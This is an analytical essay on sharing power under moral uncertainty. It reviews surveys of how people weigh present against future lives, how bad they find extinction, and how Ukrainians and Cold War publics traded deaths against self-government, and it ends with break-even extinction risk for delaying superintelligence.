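Uncertainty about which values are right gives no reason alone to share the future among different groups if every unit of resources does equal good, even though giving it all to one set of values seems reckless. Suppose there are ten groups with different moral views, only one of which is right. If a random group takes everything, there is a 10 per cent chance that all resources go to good use. On average, that is the same as giving each group a tenth, which puts exactly 10 per cent of resources to good use.

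If the groups can trade, sharing resources does better than letting a random group win. Greenblatt imagines that people with 10 per cent of resources want vast amounts of computing power for altruistic ends, while the other 90 per cent compete for status. The majority may mostly want the finest land on Earth or the best-looking stars, so the minority can buy most of the computing power cheaply. If trade let the group with the right values direct half of all useful resources, sharing would be five times as good on average as letting a random group win.

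Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that the most likely route to a mostly great future is for some people to come to hold the right values and then trade or compromise with others. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, reaches a similar conclusion for people who mainly want to reduce suffering, because he thinks parties with different values can each expect to gain more from compromise than from fighting for everything.

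Several centres of power may also make mistakes easier to correct. MacAskill's near-term aim is "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes without knowing in advance what they are. He thinks it would probably leave room for many moral views and keep many possible futures open. Dividing power doesn't guarantee this. If ten ideologies each received a territory forever, the world would be varied, but people born in one territory might be unable to change anything.

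Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes several dangers. Groups that can bargain can also make threats. If they carried these out, they could bring about what other groups most want to avoid, and the future might be worse than nothing. A majority might also forbid what a minority values most. Forethought compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

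Moral uncertainty can even favour a future built around a single vision over a pluralist one. Suppose we are 90 per cent confident in a view on which a pluralist future is worth 1 and a single-vision future is worth nothing. We give the remaining 10 per cent to a view on which the pluralist future is also worth 1 but the single-vision future is worth 1,000. The single-vision future then has an expected value of 100, against 1 for the pluralist one. This result depends on treating a unit of value on one view as equal to a unit on the other, and it's not clear that we can compare them this way. If we can't, the calculation gives us no reason to choose the single vision.

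Another objection is that splitting power guarantees the worst party a share. Suppose one power would do 1 unit of good with each unit of resources, while the other would cause suffering that counts as 4 units of harm. (MacAskill himself estimates that suffering deserves about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness.) An equal split averages −1.5 per unit of resources, as does a race with even odds. If the better power is more likely to win, it has a reason to race, at least before it counts the deaths that a race might cause. It could instead pay the other power to stop causing suffering, but that would give others a reason to threaten to cause suffering.

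## What surveys show about lives now, lives later and extinction

Economists have tried to measure how much people think later lives count by asking them to choose between imaginary government programmes that save lives at different dates. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, put such choices to about 1,000 households in Maryland, 564 in and around Washington, D.C., and 1,000 across the United States.

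In the basic question, pollution will kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now unless the government acts. The government can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes, one that saves the 100 people now or one that saves the 200 later. After hearing the answer, the interviewer usually changed the number of future lives to make the rejected programme more attractive, and asked again. Different households heard different numbers, so the researchers could estimate how many future lives the median respondent would want in exchange for one life today.

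| Delay | Future lives worth one life today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 years | About 45 | 3.8% |

The rates compound continuously, so at a rate r, one life now is worth e^(rT) lives T years from now. At 3.8 per cent for 100 years, this is e^3.8, or about 45 lives. If the five-year rate of 16.8 per cent applied for the whole century, it would be about 20 million lives.

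The median respondent doesn't discount at one steady rate. The weight on a life more than halves in the first five years, but falls by only 2.8 per cent a year between year 50 and year 100, to about a quarter of its year-50 level. Different people answered for different delays, so the figures compare groups rather than track individuals' opinions. Still, people seem to distinguish much more sharply between now and later than between later and much later.

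Many respondents were far from the median. When the delay was 100 years, 47 per cent preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 people then. But about 10 per cent at each delay would rather save fewer people in the future than more people today. Some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

### Why people choose lives today

These rates may reflect more than pure time preference. The researchers asked respondents who always chose to save lives today why they did so. In the Washington survey, 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which is close to pure time preference. But 31 per cent said technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future is uncertain. Someone who gives either of the last two answers may value a future life as much as a present one but doubt that the programme will make any difference to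 it.

Doubt of this kind can easily produce the median answer for 25 years. Suppose someone thinks the later programme has a one-in-three chance of working, and that better medicine would save half of the victims anyway. She expects the programme to make a difference to only one in six of the people it is supposed to save, so she will want six future lives for one life today even if she has no time preference. She would want 45 future lives through doubt alone only if she thought a programme for the next century had about a 2 per cent chance of saving each person.

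Respondents may also have been thinking of their families. In the national survey, 40 per cent said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, although they were not significantly more likely than others to choose saving lives now. For delays of 25 years or more, people with children under 18 at home discounted future lives more heavily. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. If so, parents who choose to save lives now might be doing so out of concern for the next generation.

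### How the wording changes the answer

*The discounting of lives saved in future generations* (Johannesson and Johansson, 1996) reports a survey that asked 850 people in Sweden to choose between saving lives in their own generation and saving lives 20, 50 or 100 years later. Like the Americans, they gave more weight to present lives.

A second survey by the same economists suggests that people do not trade present lives against future ones at a fixed rate. Johannesson and Johansson (1997), in *Saving Lives in the Present versus Saving Lives in the Future*, telephoned about 1,700 people. They asked some to compare 100 lives today with a number of future lives, and others to compare 100 future lives with a number of lives today. Reversing the question had a major effect on the trade-off, though it should have made no difference. Anyone who considers 100 lives now equal to 600 later should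 also consider 100 lives later equal to about 17 now.

In 2003 Shane Frederick, who studies decision-making, asked Americans in several ways to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later, and in many of these versions they showed no preference for their own generation. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes one of his questions, in which a programme could save either 300 lives in the respondent's own generation or 100 each in their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the equal division.

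Graham and colleagues then put similar questions to nearly 10,000 British adults. About half answered a question about three health policies, each of which would save 6 million people. Only 13 per cent chose the policy that would save 3 million people in their own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. 54 per cent chose the policy that would save 2 million in each generation, and 26 per cent chose the one that would save nobody in their own generation and 3 million in each of the next two.

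The researchers worried that people were choosing equal shares because it looked fair, without thinking about how much each generation mattered. They replaced the equal split with a policy that saved 1 million, 2 million and 3 million people in the three generations. 51 per cent chose this policy, while the share who favoured their own generation rose to 23 per cent. People were more willing to favour themselves when the choice was about flood damage, where about 30 per cent chose the policy that prevented the most floods in their own lifetimes.

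These results are hard to reconcile with the American exchange rates. If generations are 25 years apart, the median American respondent counts a life in the next generation as one-sixth of a present life, and a life in the generation after that as one-eleventh. At those rates, the policy that favours the present generation is worth about 3.4 million present lives, equal shares 2.5 million, and the policy that skips the present generation 0.8 million. The median American would therefore choose the policy that favours the present generation, which only 13 per cent of the British chose.

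One possible explanation is that "your grandchildren's generation" brings family to mind, while "100 years from now" suggests strangers. Another is that the British question is not really about later people, because each policy would start next year and last for 30 years, so many of the children and grandchildren it saved could already be alive. A pensioner who chose to save her grandchildren's generation may have preferred to save living children over living pensioners. Other evidence suggests that people prefer to save the young. When Cropper and colleagues asked about programmes that save people of different ages immediately, the median respondent judged saving one 20-year-old equal to saving about seven 60-year-olds.

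The British survey is therefore good evidence that most people don't put their own generation ahead of younger ones, but much weaker evidence about how they value people in the year 3000. The American survey does include questions about people who have not been born, though its longest delay is only a century.

When direct evidence is lacking, researchers sometimes use data on how patient people are with money. In *Towards a representative social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2024) used survey data on attitudes to time and risk from 76 countries to estimate the carbon tax that would fit each country's preferences. More populous countries tended to be more impatient, so weighting countries by population lowered the average tax. The researchers acknowledge that they had to assume a link between individual impatience and the rate at which a society should discount the future.

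Cropper and colleagues found some support for such a link, in that people who were impatient for money also tended to discount future lives more. But someone can want a prize this year and still think that a stranger's death in 2125 is as bad as one today. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) separates discounting one's own future well-being from discounting that of other people who will be alive later. We can't infer from data on impatience whether Chinese or American citizens would give up more present lives to protect future ones.

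### Whether people think extinction is uniquely bad

Parfit guessed that most people would think the step from peace to near-extinction was worse than the step from near-extinction to extinction. To test this, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills everyone. They did not mention nuclear war, as Parfit had, and they replaced his 99 per cent with 80 per cent to make it more plausible that humanity could recover.

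In most groups, more than four-fifths of people ranked no catastrophe best, the 80 per cent catastrophe second and extinction worst. The researchers then asked only these people which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80 per cent catastrophe or the one between that catastrophe and extinction. They counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

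Other participants answered versions of the question that changed the victims, the harm or the information about the future. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, whose extinction would have little effect on humans. In another, it made people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity could recover from the 80 per cent catastrophe but not from extinction. In the last, they read that unless humanity went extinct, it would survive for a very long time and life would improve in every respect, with no more war, crime or sadness.

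The table shows the percentage of each group who found extinction uniquely bad. The final column covers people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The researchers found them mainly through the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
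|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

As Parfit expected, most people did not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues think this is partly because people feel strongly for the victims and partly because they neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and infertility versions of the question were meant to make people focus less on the victims, and in Britain both roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the United States, the increase for infertility was not statistically significant.

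However, concern about deaths can't be the whole explanation. Nobody dies in the infertility version, yet most people still thought the step to 80 per cent infertility was worse than the step to a world with no more children. Perhaps they counted the people who would lose the chance to have a family. This is a harm to people alive now, so it fits the person-affecting view.

The effect of the reminder is harder to interpret. Some people may not have thought about the long term until the researchers mentioned it, in which case their new answer is probably closer to their considered view. Others may have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers expected. The reminder may also have corrected a misunderstanding, because the basic version didn't say whether civilisation would recover. Someone who expected the 80 per cent catastrophe to destroy civilisation permanently could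 choose the first step even if she cared greatly about later people.

Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest careful thought may lead people to this view. It may, but the test did not make anyone think harder about extinction, and people who do well on it may differ from others in many ways. The people focused on existential risk may have found extinction uniquely bad because they had already come across Parfit's argument, or they may have joined the cause because they already agreed with him. The basic version also included only 28 of them.

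Describing a wonderful future had the largest effect. People therefore seem to care about what would happen after a catastrophe, at least when told it would be very good. Similarly, in an earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, with a correlation of 0.51. On average, respondents expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, rating it 4.5 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant about as good.

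The researchers also asked these Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, which is close to asking whether they accept the total view. The average answer was again about 4.5, just above the midpoint of 4. People who agreed were more likely to consider extinction bad, but the correlation was only 0.22. So people's views of extinction may depend more on what they expect the future to be like than on whether they think adding happy people makes the world better.

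### How much the later people count

The question about the two steps is a limited measure of how much people care about later generations. If 8 billion people are alive, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion and extinction kills the other 1.6 billion. Suppose that humanity would recover quickly from the first catastrophe, and that someone considers the loss of all later people as bad as L billion present deaths. She should find the step to extinction worse only if 1.6 + L is greater than 6.4, which means L must be more than 4.8.

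Extinction would then be at least 1.6 times as bad as the deaths it causes, or as bad as at least 12.8 billion present deaths. Someone who chooses the other step thinks it is less than 1.6 times as bad. Two people would therefore give the same answer if one thought extinction was twice as bad as 8 billion deaths and the other thought it was a million times as bad. They would also give the same answer if they cared equally about later people but one expected humanity to last a thousand times as long as the other did.

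We can try to estimate L from the exchange rates that Cropper and colleagues found, using the 100 million new lives a year assumed earlier. At a constant annual discount rate of 3.8 per cent, all future lives count for about 2.6 billion present lives (100 million divided by 0.038). This is below 4.8 billion, so a typical respondent shouldn't find extinction uniquely bad.

But the same researchers also considered a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. In this model, a life T years away counts for about 1/T^0.8 of a present life, so a life 100 years away counts for about one-fortieth. Together, the lives from one year to a million years from now count for about 7.4 billion present lives, so a typical respondent should find extinction uniquely bad.

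The two models give similar weights to a life a century from now, and the survey has no evidence about longer delays. A falling discount rate fits the answers across all five delays better than a constant rate does, but it is still difficult to choose between the models with these data. The claim that the public gives almost no weight to the long-run future is an extrapolation from answers about the next hundred years.

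### Where people rank preventing extinction

Most people think human extinction would be bad, but that doesn't show how much they would give up to prevent it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed Americans and Chinese people on both questions in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Of 185 Americans, 69 per cent said it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next century, as did 70 per cent of 143 Chinese people. About a quarter of the Americans and a fifth of the Chinese thought it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than one in ten in each country thought it would be good.

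The similarity between the countries is interesting because the United States and China are the most likely rivals in a race for superintelligence. But the samples are small enough that a real difference of about 10 percentage points could have gone undetected. Participants in an online survey may also differ from the rest of their country, and they certainly differ from the people who govern it.

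The question was about humanity going extinct, which could happen gradually as people had fewer children, so the result also doesn't show that a quarter of Americans don't mind if everyone dies. When asked, participants were split roughly evenly between imagining a sudden extinction and a gradual one, though most expected a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. The strongest reasons they gave for why extinction would be bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying, and only the last is wholly about present deaths.

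The priority people give to preventing extinction depends on what they compare it with. When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world was spending 2 per cent of its income on this and should spend 11 per cent. Participants did not have to pay anything themselves or say what the world should stop spending money on.

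In a later survey, 251 Americans ranked eight problems in order of importance. On average, they put preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. They disagreed more about extinction than about any other problem, so a fair number must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

The median American in this survey put the chance of extinction within a century at about 5 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that is 400 million expected deaths, even without counting everyone who would have lived later. Someone who cared only about deaths and took their own estimate seriously would have good reason to rank extinction higher, unless they doubted that much could be done about it. The low ranking therefore may not mean that people care about present suffering and neglect the future.

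Few people seem to have thought that nothing could be done. In the sample of 185, 92 per cent said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. More likely, people do not combine their beliefs about the size and chance of a disaster in the way an expected-value calculation requires.

Coleman and colleagues tested this by asking how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in China. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median was 20 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people has the same expected death toll as the certain destruction of 1,600 cities of a million people each. It is hard to believe that anyone would wait for a danger that large before making it the top priority, so the answers probably show that people do not multiply the probability of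 extinction by the number of deaths.

Half of the participants in this experiment first considered a risk that would kill everyone in one city of a million people. This made the scale of extinction easier to appreciate, and their median threshold for extinction fell to 9.5 per cent. But when they chose between spending on extinction risks and on five current problems, such as healthcare and homelessness, they did not give extinction significantly higher priority than the other half did.

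Teaching people to calculate expected value did not help either. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences. Most could do this in practice questions about other risks. The researchers then told them to apply the method to extinction, but their priorities were almost the same as those of people without the training. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was lower, at 5 per cent compared with 12 per cent for the untrained group.

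The researchers suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Alternatively, participants may have treated the percentages as rough expressions of worry, so "thirty per cent" might have meant only "much more likely than I think it is now". This would explain why changing the number had so little effect on what people wanted to spend money on.

The stated priorities were not very stable across experiments, though. In the experiment that mentioned the city, people on average slightly preferred spending on extinction risks to spending on the five current problems. Two months later, in the experiment with training, people on average preferred the current problems on the same scale. Participants in the two experiments had answered different questions beforehand, which may have affected their answers more than anything the researchers deliberately varied.

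### Concern for later people and concern for control

None of these researchers asked about who would govern the survivors. In the surveys about pollution and health, the respondent's own government stays in charge whichever programme it chooses. In the very good future that Schubert and colleagues described, the survivors of the 80 per cent catastrophe eventually recover and live happily, but the researchers didn't specify whether their rulers are Americans, Chinese or AIs. Someone who would risk her life to avoid foreign rule could therefore answer every question the same way as someone who doesn't mind who governs.

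We therefore cannot infer w, the weight on deaths, from the answers, because they are evidence of how bad people find everyone's death but not of how much they value control. Suppose two Americans both think extinction is as bad as 12 billion present deaths, or 1.5 times as bad as the deaths it causes. One thinks gaining full control is worth as much as saving 120 million lives, so her w is 100. The other thinks it is worth as much as saving 24 billion lives, so his w is 0.5. Both would say the 80 per cent catastrophe is the greater step.

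People's survey answers change when a very good future is described to them, which suggests that many people care how well later people live. That concern could make them want their own side in charge if they expect a rival to govern badly, but it also gives them a reason to avoid extinction.

To measure how much people care about control, a researcher would have to vary who governs separately from how many people die and how well the survivors live. For example, she could describe a permanent foreign government under which people would be as healthy, rich and free in their private lives as they are now, and ask respondents whether they would accept it to prevent a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population. She could then lower the number of deaths until they refused.

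## How people trade lives against political control in war and occupation

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) reports an experiment from July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, in which 1,160 Ukrainians chose between strategies for continuing the war. The experiment separately varied how many people would die under each strategy and who would govern Ukraine afterwards.

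The same researchers repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original death tolls and half saw much higher ones (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026, *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*).

| Feature of the strategy | Original version | Higher-cost version |
|---|---|---|
| Likely outcome | Full autonomy; neutrality without EU or NATO membership; or a ceasefire with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv | Same |
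| Territory that Ukraine recognises as Russian | None; Crimea; or Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Same |
| Civilian deaths | 6,000; 12,000; or 24,000 | Same |
| Military deaths | 6,000; 12,000; or 24,000 | 40,000; 80,000; or 160,000 |
| Chance of a Russian nuclear strike | 0%; 5%; or 15% | 5%; 10%; or 45% |
| Period | Next three months | Next year |

The researchers drew each feature at random, so a strategy could combine full autonomy with heavy losses, or a Russian-controlled government with light ones. This random variation lets them estimate how much each feature alone changes the chance that people choose a strategy. In the repeat, each person chose one strategy from each of four pairs.

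| Result | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in support if Russia would control the government | 36 points | About 31 points |
| Fall in support if Ukraine would give up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | 20 points | 12 points |
| People who rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| People who chose to keep all territory once a Russian-controlled government was no longer an option | 72% | 65% |

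Deaths made much less difference. When the two strategies led to different political or territorial outcomes, higher death tolls and higher nuclear risk each changed support by less than 6 points. When the outcomes were the same, people gave much more weight to both. So people cared about deaths, but they gave up very little territory or self-government to prevent them.

Ukrainians' resistance to losing territory and to neutrality weakened between 2022 and 2025, while their opposition to a Russian-controlled government hardly changed. Many seem to distinguish between getting less than they want and having someone else rule them.

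### Whether Ukrainians would resist at any cost

Respondents' answers don't fully support Dill and colleagues' conclusion that Ukrainians reject Russian control categorically, whatever the consequences. Suppose someone considers a Russian-controlled government as bad as a million deaths. Leaving the nuclear risk aside, she would reject it in every pair of strategies that let her choose full autonomy, because the two death tolls never differed by more than 138,000. Her answers would look categorical even though she would accept Russian control to prevent more than a million deaths.

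The researchers also tested whether deaths mattered more when the outcome was worse, which they would expect if people judged whether the costs were proportionate to the benefits. They found no significant difference. This result doesn't rule out every kind of trade-off, because someone who subtracts deaths from benefits at a fixed rate need not show a difference either.

The higher-cost version provides better evidence against a fixed rate. Its largest number of military deaths was 160,000 instead of 24,000, yet high military losses had no greater effect on people's choices. A Russian-controlled government lowered support at least five times as much as high losses did. If we took this ratio as an exchange rate, avoiding such a government would be worth more than 90,000 military deaths in the original version and more than 600,000 in the higher-cost one. Two similar groups of Ukrainians,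 interviewed in the same weeks, are unlikely to have differed this much.

A likely explanation is that both versions described the highest toll as about twice the losses in an earlier period of the war, and people may have reacted to "twice as many" while paying little attention to the number itself. This would fit Coleman and colleagues' finding that people did not seem to multiply probabilities by deaths when considering extinction. Tripling the highest nuclear risk from 15 to 45 per cent had a larger effect, but only by 4 points.

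Some people may also have rejected Russian control to save lives. The death tolls covered only the next three months or the next year. Someone who expected a Russian-controlled government to kill or imprison its opponents for decades could think that surrender would lead to more deaths than resistance.

Ethnic Russians in Ukraine were much less opposed to concessions than ethnic Ukrainians, and people more affected by the war were less opposed than those less affected. But the more affected group did not react more strongly to the death tolls. Perhaps they were more pessimistic about what Ukraine could achieve, or cared less about the territory, but we can't tell which from the experiment.

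The samples also leave out many Ukrainians, because the researchers interviewed people only in unoccupied parts of the country. The Nation (2024) makes a similar complaint about national polls, which miss roughly 6.5 million people who have left the country as well as those under Russian control. People who fled may well weigh safety against self-government differently from people who stayed, though we can't assume that refugees want peace on Russia's terms.

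In 2024, Bakke, Toal and O'Loughlin wrote that a growing number of war-weary Ukrainians would reluctantly give up territory to save lives. Dill and colleagues cite this as an example of commentary that exaggerates war fatigue, but the two results are compatible. In their own data, opposition to giving up territory fell, and 35 per cent did not insist on keeping all of it once Russian control of the government was no longer an option. Their interviews ended on 9 January 2025, a month before Donald Trump announced he was pursuing a deal to end the war, so they don't cover Ukrainians' reactions to the negotiations that followed.

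### Deaths and the chance of success

Western publics seem to be more sensitive to the costs of war. Dill and colleagues cite *Success Matters* (2005), Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's study of American sensitivity to casualties in Iraq, as part of the evidence that support for war depends on its costs and benefits. On this account, people tolerate more deaths when they think their side is likely to win.

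If a war will kill 10,000 people and has an 80 per cent chance of success, the expected number of deaths per success is 12,500. If the chance is 20 per cent, it is 50,000. Someone who thinks victory is worth 30,000 lives should therefore support the war in the first case and oppose it in the second, even though she values a life the same in both.

The Ukrainian experiment doesn't test this, because it gave a likely outcome for each strategy but no probability. However, the share of Ukrainians who said they believed Ukraine would win fell from 97 per cent at the start of the invasion to 88 per cent by the end of 2024. This might help explain why they had become more willing to give up territory, but many other things had changed too.

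Comparisons between Ukrainians and Americans also require care because most research on Western publics concerns wars abroad, in which defeat would not put a foreign government in charge at home. An American who wanted to leave Iraq after several thousand deaths might accept far more deaths to prevent a foreign power from occupying part of the United States. The contrast may therefore come from what was at stake, not from a difference in how the two nations value lives.

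### Nuclear war or communist rule

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people in the West to imagine this threat to their own countries, with far more deaths. During the Berlin crisis, Gallup asked Britons, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" According to Time magazine, 31 per cent chose "Red", 21 per cent preferred nuclear war to communist rule, and 48 per cent refused to answer.

Americans appear to have been much more willing to fight than Britons. Cold War Civil Defense's *Better Dead Than Red* reports that 82 per cent of Americans preferred nuclear war to communism in a 1961 poll. Even among Britons who gave an answer, about 40 per cent chose war, half the American share. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were worded, and *Better Dead Than Red* does not give the American wording.

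Part of the gap may also reflect different beliefs about surviving. Time reported that only 3 per cent of Britons thought they had a good chance of living through an all-out nuclear war. Several months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Gallup asked Americans about their own chances, and 5 per cent said "very good", 37 per cent said "just 50-50" and 52 per cent said "poor".

Suppose someone scores dying in the war at 0 and surviving it under her own government at 1. If she thinks that she has an even chance of surviving, and that the war would keep the communists out, she should prefer war if life under communist rule scores below 0.5. If she thinks her chance is 5 per cent, communist rule has to score below 0.05. An American and a Briton could therefore dislike communism equally and still give opposite answers. (This counts only her own life, and it ignores how miserable survival might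 be.)

Other Cold War polls are less useful because they don't specify a nuclear war. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *When Americans would send in the troops* (1982), 83 per cent of 2,748 Americans told Gallup International that they would rather fight than submit to Soviet domination. But Voorhoeve, in *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe*, describes a growing group of "nuclear pacifists" in this period, most of whom had no objection in principle to conventional arms. A nuclear pacifist could honestly say that she would rather fight than submit, and still refuse to fight a nuclear war.

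By the 1984 election, polls showed that Americans thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange, according to *Public mood*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. Most still opposed communism, but they did not want to be assertive with the Soviet Union. If the 1961 majority depended partly on the belief that many people would survive, we would expect it to shrink as that belief faded. These polls did not repeat the 1961 question, so we can't tell how far it did.

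Some people may have refused to answer the British question because they rejected the choice. The American diplomat George Kennan said it was better to be "Red than dead". *Civil Defense* replies that since the Second World War the United States had managed to remain free and avoid nuclear war, so it did not have to choose. This is a reasonable answer for a government that can deter its enemy, but it doesn't show what people would prefer if deterrence failed.

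Others may have had no settled opinion. Rattinger, in *The Federal Republic of Germany*, warns that polls on security can produce "non-attitudes", answers that people make up on the spot and soon forget. Some West Germans supported a strong conventional defence and also named the military as the first place to cut spending. They could also agree both with NATO's decision to prepare new missiles for Europe and with the demand not to deploy any. "Red or dead" is a simpler question than those about spending or missiles, but few people will have thought hard about how many deaths they would accept to avoid Soviet rule.

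Polls about actual policies give some idea of how people behave when the danger is closer. In September 1962, a month before the missile crisis, about half of Americans thought sending troops into Cuba would probably lead to all-out war with the Soviet Union. Smith (2003), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, reports that 19 per cent of this group supported an invasion, compared with 36 per cent of those who thought such a war unlikely. Fear of war therefore seems to have reduced support for an invasion, but it can't be the only reason people opposed one, since 57 per cent of those who thought all-out war unlikely were also against it. Two-fifths of Americans expected Cubans to overthrow Fidel Castro themselves within two or three years, which would have made an invasion unnecessary.

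Americans were far more willing to support a step that might lead to war. When John F. Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba, he warned that it could lead to casualties and spoke of the danger of worldwide nuclear war. Within hours, Gallup interviewed 553 people who had heard the speech, and 84 per cent approved of the blockade. They may have thought war was unlikely or that doing nothing would be more dangerous, but people who would refuse to start a nuclear war may still support a policy that makes one more likely.

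### When an offer of peace makes people angrier

Research on sacred values questions our assumption so far that people can compare self-government with lives, even at a very high exchange rate. People treat a sacred value, such as devotion to God or a claim to a homeland, as a moral duty and refuse to exchange it for money or comfort. Ginges and Atran argue that such values help explain why people sometimes act on principle rather than on the likely results when the two conflict.

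*Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments on how Israelis and Palestinians responded to proposed compromises over issues they considered sacred. Violent opposition to a compromise increased when it came with a material incentive and decreased when the other side made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

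The effect of the material incentive is surprising because it should only make the deal better. Someone who wants $2 million for a house would refuse $1 million, but would still consider it a better offer than nothing. But someone who treats the issue as sacred may take the money as an insult, because it suggests that her loyalty can be bought. For the same reason, a mourner might forgive the driver who killed her brother if he apologized sincerely, but be furious if he offered her cash instead.

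Offers of peace, like offers of money, could backfire. The anthropologist Scott Atran writes, in a text circulated by Library of Social Science (2018), that people in several countries became more willing to use violence when researchers offered them a guarantee of life free from political violence. This is close to offering present lives in exchange for political control, and it made some people less willing to accept the exchange.

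A symbolic compromise may work because it treats the two sides as equals, each giving up something sacred. It may also work because giving up a claim that an enemy has fought over for decades is evidence that the enemy wants peace, so people have more reason to expect it to keep the agreement. People may also distrust a generous material offer from an enemy and look for a trick. Distrust could explain why such an offer has no effect, but it less easily explains why the offer would make people more violent than no offer at all.

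The participants in these experiments had much more at stake than volunteers answering questions about imaginary dilemmas. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on random samples of three groups involved in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and contrasts them with the American college students researchers often rely on. But people who say they support violence may not commit it, and Ginges and Atran note that usually only a small part of a population commits violent acts for a sacred cause.

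Ukrainians may treat self-government as sacred, or they may weigh it against lives and give it very great weight. Their answers fit both explanations equally well. To distinguish the two, researchers could add a benefit to the strategy that ends in a Russian-controlled government, such as money to rebuild every damaged city. If people are weighing self-government against other things, a few more of them should accept that strategy. If they consider self-government sacred, the offer might make them reject the strategy more firmly.

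If a government offers aid or promises of safety to win its rival's consent to a power-sharing agreement, the offer might make the rival's citizens angrier. An agreement that leaves each nation in charge of itself is less likely to have this effect, because nobody has to trade away their self-government. But if both sides consider the same thing sacred, they may be unable to divide it.

### How far these cases apply to long-run control

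Ukrainians know who would rule them if they lost the war, and they have seen how Russia treats people in places it has occupied. Nobody has comparable experience of rule by a superintelligent AI system, or by a foreign government that uses one. People might fear an unknown ruler more than a known enemy, or they might fear it less because it hasn't killed their relatives. We can't tell from evidence about Russia which reaction to expect.

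The loss of control would also last longer. Communist rule in Eastern Europe ended in the late 1980s, so a young person who chose "Red" during the Berlin crisis could have lived to see it fall. A government with an AI police force might never fall. This is a reason to resist it more strongly, but only for someone who cares about the distant future. The median respondent to Cropper and colleagues' survey discounted future lives steeply. Someone who discounts future freedom at the same rate may consider a thousand years of such rule little worse than a hundred.

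The number of deaths is a more serious difference. The largest gap in deaths between two strategies, 138,000, was about 0.3 per cent of Ukraine's pre-war population of about 44 million. A Ukrainian who accepts those deaths expects more than 99 per cent of Ukrainians to survive and govern themselves. If everyone died, nobody would be left to benefit from self-government.

The experiment puts only a loose limit on w, the weight on deaths, when everyone (here, all Ukrainians) is at risk. Suppose a Ukrainian counts each death equally and would accept 138,000 more deaths to avoid foreign rule. The deaths of all 44 million Ukrainians would be about 320 times as bad as those 138,000, so her w could be anything below about 320. With a w of 300, she would refuse to gamble for self-government if the chance of killing everyone was above about 0.3 per cent. With a w of 0.5, she would accept a chance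 of up to two in three. Both values are consistent with rejecting a Russian-controlled government at every death toll in the experiment.

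## How much extinction risk people would accept to save lives sooner

A power split could lead to more deaths if it slowed AI development, because people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure. For someone who cares only about present deaths, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it would make AI.

### The break-even risk

About 8.2 billion people are alive, and 62 million of them, roughly 0.75 per cent, die each year. Suppose superintelligence will either kill everyone or prevent all of these deaths. Someone who gives equal weight to every living person, and none to anyone else, should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the risk of everyone dying by at least about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.25 per cent.

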